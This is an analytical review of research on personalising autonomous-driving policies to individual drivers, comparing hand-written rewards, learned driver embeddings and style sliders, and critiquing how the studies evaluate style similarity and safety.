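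Hand-written rewards are also still used, and they still have familiar problems. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* describes a system that learns weights on speed, acceleration and motion sickness. When the researchers made one simulated passenger more prone to motion sickness, the system mainly shifted weight from speed to acceleration. Acceleration also affects later sickness, so different sets of weights could explain similar preferences.

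### Recognising drivers from recorded signals

The best evidence that hand-written features miss individual patterns comes from driving on real roads. For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people in 115 vehicle models. They tested whether a model could identify if two driving samples came from the same person, using people who were not in its training data. The score is the probability that the model rates a same-driver pair as more alike than a different-driver pair, so 0.5 is chance.

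A classifier that used hand-written descriptors of the driving scored 0.707. A neural network scored 0.935 after learning to turn each minute of driving into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for samples from the same driver. Wang and colleagues then compared only samples that matched in vehicle model, type of situation, speed range and, where it applied, headway range. The classifier's score fell to 0.550, close to chance, while the neural network still scored 0.811.

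The test is somewhat unfair to the descriptors. Two people who differ mainly in speed and headway seldom form a matched pair, so the matching removes real differences in style as well as in traffic. The researchers also meant the descriptors as a simple baseline, and a better list might have done better. Still, the network found differences between drivers that remained after the matching, which the descriptors mostly failed to do.

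The network still needs measurements, even though it does not need formulas. Its main inputs include speed, acceleration, jerk, the curvature of the path, position in the lane, and the distance and headway to the car ahead. None of these indicates an oncoming truck, so the network cannot learn that a driver moves aside for one.

Recognising a driver is also different from predicting what they will do. When Wang and colleagues took the embedding that was best at recognising drivers and gave it to a model that predicts acceleration and curvature over the next few seconds, the model's error rose by 0.2%. A different summary of each person's driving reduced the error, but only by 0.4% to 1.4%. Some habits may identify a person but have little effect on the next few seconds of driving, so an embedding that tells drivers apart doesn't necessarily describe their preferences.

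### Retraining a policy for one driver

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with A Thousand Faces*, retrained a driving policy separately for each person. They recorded 50 people driving the same simulated routes several times, for 55 hours in total. The repeated drives help separate a person's habits from chance variation in a single drive. They are releasing the data as *Person2Drive*, which covers four routes.

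To describe style, the researchers computed many indicators from the recordings and kept the ten that varied most between drivers. The candidates included time to collision, overtakes per kilometre and acceleration. The method then works in three steps:

1. A general driving policy learns from data that did not come from these drivers.
2. A small network, which the researchers call a style reward model, learns to estimate the ten indicators from a path.
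3. The policy proposes 20 paths for each moment of a person's recorded driving. Training moves the indicators of these paths towards those of the person's real path, while also reducing the ordinary error in position. Only the last part of the policy, which produces the path, changes.

The style reward model learns to reproduce ten hand-designed numbers in a form that the training procedure can use. Despite its name, it does not learn what a driver values. Two paths with the same ten values are equally good under the style target, just as two drives with equal feature values are equally good under a reward. The policy may still learn something about the rest of the person's driving from the ordinary position error, so what the ten numbers leave out is not lost as completely as it would be in a weighted sum.

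Choosing indicators by how much they vary can also miss what people care about. It would keep overtaking frequency if people differ widely in how often they overtake, even if they do not much mind how often a car does it for them. If nearly everyone leaves a similar distance to lorries, it could drop that indicator even though people may care about it a great deal. The selection also does not check whether an indicator is consistent for one person, so a measure that fluctuates randomly from drive to drive can rank above one that differs slightly but reliably between people.

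### How close the retrained policies came

Dong and colleagues compare two sets of drives by the distributions of their indicators. The distance between the distributions, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is zero when they are identical. The similarity score is

similarity = 1 / (1 + MMD)

The method scored 0.7055, compared with 0.6591 for inverse reinforcement learning and 0.6796 for preference learning. In an earlier version of the paper, with 30 drivers, it scored 0.6840, only slightly more than the 0.6652 for the original policy without personalisation.

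By this similarity measure, a policy retrained on someone's driving was hardly more like that person than another human driver was. Different drives by the same person had a similarity of 0.941, and drives by different people had a similarity of 0.681. Even the method's higher result, 0.7055, was only about 9% of the way from the different-person score to the same-person score.

This comparison may be too harsh, because a simulated policy can differ from all human drivers for reasons unrelated to style. A fairer test would compare each retrained policy with its own driver and with the other 49. If it were no closer to its own driver than to the others, the training would have made it drive more like people in general.

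The same question affects the preference study, in which 50 people compared the personalised driving with that of the original policy. The personalised version won 76% and 72% of the choices on the two reported measures. If each person answered once per measure, 72% is 36 of 50, a result that guessing would rarely produce (p = .003). But the original policy did not drive very well. In the earlier version of the paper, retraining raised the average driving score from 58.22 to 72.78. People may therefore have preferred the personalised version because it drove better, whether or not it drove like them. To test this, the study would need to include a policy retrained for somebody else.

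The earlier version also compared the same ten drivers across four scenes. Drives by the same person had similarities of at least 0.91 within a scene, but 0.60 to 0.73 between scenes. The average similarity between different people was 0.65. By these indicators, a person's driving differed about as much from one road to another as it did from another person's driving. The indicators may describe how a person drives on a particular road, in which case a policy retrained on one route might not suit that person on the next.

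### Placing a new driver among known ones

Retraining a policy for every customer would be expensive, so *Drive My Way* uses one policy for everyone and gives it an embedding of the current driver. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator. One network turns each person's profile into an embedding, and another turns short stretches of their driving into embeddings. Training moves a profile embedding and a driving embedding closer together if they come from the same person and further apart otherwise.

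The formula has the same form as the choice model for several options. For a stretch of driving, it gives profile m the probability

P(m) = exp(sₘ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

where sₘ is the similarity between the embedding of profile m and that of the driving, and τ controls how sharply the probability favours the most similar profile. With τ = 0.25, a similarity of 0.8 for the right profile and 0.3 for each of two others gives the right one a probability of 79%. Training raises this probability.

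The policy then learns by trial and error, starting from a general driving model and making small changes to its speed and steering. Its reward for matching a person depends on how closely each action resembles what that person did, so this stage needs no list of driving features. It still relies on a hand-written assumption about style, because the researchers create more examples by scaling one person's actions to represent another driver. If the second driver used half as much throttle on average, the natural rule would halve the first driver's throttle at every moment. (The printed formula has the ratio the other way round, which would double the throttle, so it is probably a misprint.) Either way, the rule uses the same ratio in every situation, though the second driver might accelerate more gently than the first from traffic lights but harder onto a motorway.

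For this stage, the researchers used 25 drivers and kept five for testing. They grouped the drivers by their recorded driving, then counted how often the policy's driving on 12 test routes fell into the right person's group. Ten evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how similar the policy's driving was to the person's own. The comparison method, MORL-PD, gives its policy a person's preferences about speed and comfort, so it resembles a short list of hand-coded features.

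| Driver | Seen in training | Right group, *Drive My Way* | Right group, MORL-PD | Rating, *Drive My Way* | Rating, MORL-PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| D2 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.58 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| D3 | No | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| D4 | No | 0.83 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The scores for the unseen drivers correspond to 10 of 12 routes, only one fewer than for the seen drivers. This is encouraging evidence that the policy can use what it learned from some people to drive like others. The comparison with MORL-PD is less informative about features, because the two methods also use different driving policies.

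Matching a driver's group does not establish a match to the individual, because two people in the same group can differ in ways the score does not measure. The evaluators judged how closely the driving resembled a person's past driving, which may not be how that person wants to be driven.

The embedding also depends only on the profile once training is over, so two people who give the same answers get the same embedding, and the same ride in the same situation, however differently they drive. Omitting a question from the questionnaire can therefore have much the same effect as omitting a feature from a reward. An engineer could reduce this risk by computing a new driver's embedding from both their answers and a few minutes of their driving.

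### Where the hand-written reward returns

*Drive My Way* uses a different reward when a person gives an instruction such as "I'm in a rush":

R = wₛ × safety + wₑ × efficiency + w꜀ × comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term falls as the car's speed moves away from a preferred speed, and the comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. The preferred speed can change with the instruction, so this reward avoids the fixed peak of the simulator's speed feature. But the comfort term is the same for every ride within the limits, however gentle. If the acceleration limit is 2 m/s², for example, accelerating at 0.2 m/s² gets the same comfort reward as accelerating at 1.9 m/s². The term also doesn't measure how suddenly the acceleration starts.

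Although the policy may be a large neural network, its range of instructed styles depended largely on the weights of these three hand-written terms. When the weights could change with the instruction, the efficiency measure was 18.8% higher under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones. With fixed weights, the difference was only 2.6%, even though the safety and comfort thresholds still varied.

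*PersonaDrive* (2026) replaces a hand-designed reward with demonstrations. Fifteen people drove in a simulator under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, and the policy retrieves demonstrations in the requested style as it drives. Its driving score was 6.7% to 11.6% higher than that of *Drive My Way*, depending on the style. Using demonstrations removes the need to define each style by a formula, but the available styles are still limited to the three in the instructions, and people told to drive aggressively may not drive as they would when in a hurry.

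### Style as a single number

In STAGE, by Liu and colleagues, a user can set the driving style to any number from −1 to 1, which allows finer distinctions than categories do. A network learns this scale from pairs of actions, using the usual choice model to predict which action in each pair is more aggressive. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* gives owners a coarser choice of five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, which affect the car's speed and how often it changes lanes.

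Liu and colleagues labelled the comparisons with a rule so that people didn't have to judge every pair. The rule gives an action a higher aggressiveness score for more speed and more throttle. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises as the distance to it shrinks and as the car moves further from its lane line. The network learns a smooth style value, but these four hand-coded features define style.

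A single value also ties together settings that people may want to choose separately. One passenger might like to travel fast with a long gap to the car ahead, while another prefers a lower speed and does not mind a short gap. Moving the slider up makes the car more aggressive in general, so neither can get the combination they want. Sheng and colleagues found a group of slow drivers who followed closely, which suggests that speed and distance do not always go together.

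STAGE also learns variation in how people drive that the style value does not explain, and stores it in a second part of the network. The full system safely completed an average of 92.1% of the distance in 20 simulated scenarios, compared with 62.1% without this part. But when the system drives, it sets all the variables in this part to zero to get the most reliable behaviour. If one of them had captured a preference for the right-hand lane, the user could not select it.

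The researchers acknowledge that the same style value can seem aggressive in one scene and mild in another. It might produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so the driver may have to keep adjusting the slider. They say the method could learn several style values at once but would need more data to cover their combinations.

### What a style score can hide

A learned policy may pick up a habit that no engineer listed, but researchers will not know this if their measure of style omits the habit. Suppose a driver moves aside for oncoming trucks, and the style score contains only speed and headway. The score would rank a policy that matches the driver's speed and headway almost perfectly but never moves aside above one that matches them less closely but does move aside.

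For simplicity, suppose each policy drives the same way every time, at a distance d from the driver's values for speed and headway. With a standard choice of similarity function, exp(−d²), the discrepancy is

MMD = √(2 − 2 exp(−d²))

If d is 0.1 for policy A and 0.3 for policy B, their similarity scores are 0.88 and 0.71. A would score well above B even if the driver found A's behaviour near trucks unbearable. Researchers who used this score to choose between methods would then reject the one that had learned what mattered to the driver.

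The problem gets worse when training and evaluation use the same list. Dong and colleagues trained their policies to match ten indicators and then measured similarity with those indicators, which favours their method over one that learns something outside the list. Liu and colleagues also checked STAGE's imitation of human driving with the style value that STAGE had learned. In both cases, a high score means that the training reached its target, but the target may not describe the driver. Training can also fail to reproduce behaviour that the score leaves out, as it can with an incomplete reward.

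Other benchmarks also use hand-written measures, but they separate style from safety differently. *StyleDrive* (2025) applies the same rules for traffic safety and staying on the road to every style, but varies how it scores comfort, progress and time to collision. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) first discards trajectories whose style changes the safety verdict. It then measures how much harder and jerkier the driving is than a human reference, which is its main validated measure, and how much tighter the gaps are. Separating safety from style prevents a dangerous drive from earning a good style score, but these two measures don't capture whether a car uses the lane its passenger likes.

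Dong and colleagues could test for this with data they already have. They ranked at least 20 indicators and used only the top ten, so they could check whether retraining on those ten also brought a policy closer to its driver on the others. If it did, the policy would have learned more than its targets. This check would still miss anything that none of the indicators measure. To look for that, researchers could show people pairs of drives with matching style scores and ask which they prefer, as with the tied pairs used to detect a missing feature in a reward.

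### Data, inspection and safety limits

A learned representation is attractive mainly because it can use patterns nobody has named. It can also share what it learns across people. Wang and colleagues' network learned from 212 drivers and could then correctly identify a new person from only five minutes of driving 44% of the time, about 33 times the rate of guessing. A separate model for each person would have to learn the relevant patterns from those five minutes alone.

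Data for the shared part are hard to collect, though. Dong and colleagues recorded over an hour of driving per person in a simulator. Everyday recordings are easier to gather in bulk, but the amount per driver is uneven. In *DriveDNA*, the median driver contributed 20 minutes of driving, excluding time stopped, and ten people accounted for 39% of the total. The participants had also installed an aftermarket driving system, so they may not represent drivers in general. A preference that few of them shared could be missing from the learned representation because the training data contained too few examples of it.

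A learned embedding is also harder to inspect. A single number in it usually has no clear meaning, whereas an engineer can interpret a weight on headway, even though a missing feature may have distorted it. Wang and colleagues tested what else they could predict from their embeddings. A network that saw only video recognised unseen drivers with a score of 0.937, but this fell to 0.675 under matched conditions, probably because the network had learned to recognise the roads that people used. The embedding from vehicle signals also contained much information about the route. Engineers should check that a personalised car responds to the driver's habits rather than the routes they drive.

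Safety limits are harder to set when style is part of the policy. In one test of *Drive My Way* with sudden braking ahead, an aggressive instruction lowered one driver's score from 95.1 to 84.0, while the scores of three others fell by three points or less. The same instruction can therefore be riskier with one driver's embedding than with another's, so testing an average driver is not enough. With a weighted sum of reward features, an engineer can calculate how much safety a set of weights trades for speed.

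In the earlier version of their experiment, Dong and colleagues added a rule outside the network that made the car brake if the vehicle ahead was less than 6 metres away or a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away. They acknowledge that such measures limit how much of a driver's style the car can express. If a driver normally creeps to within 4 metres of the vehicle ahead in a queue, the car would brake too early for them, and retraining the policy on more of their driving would not change that.
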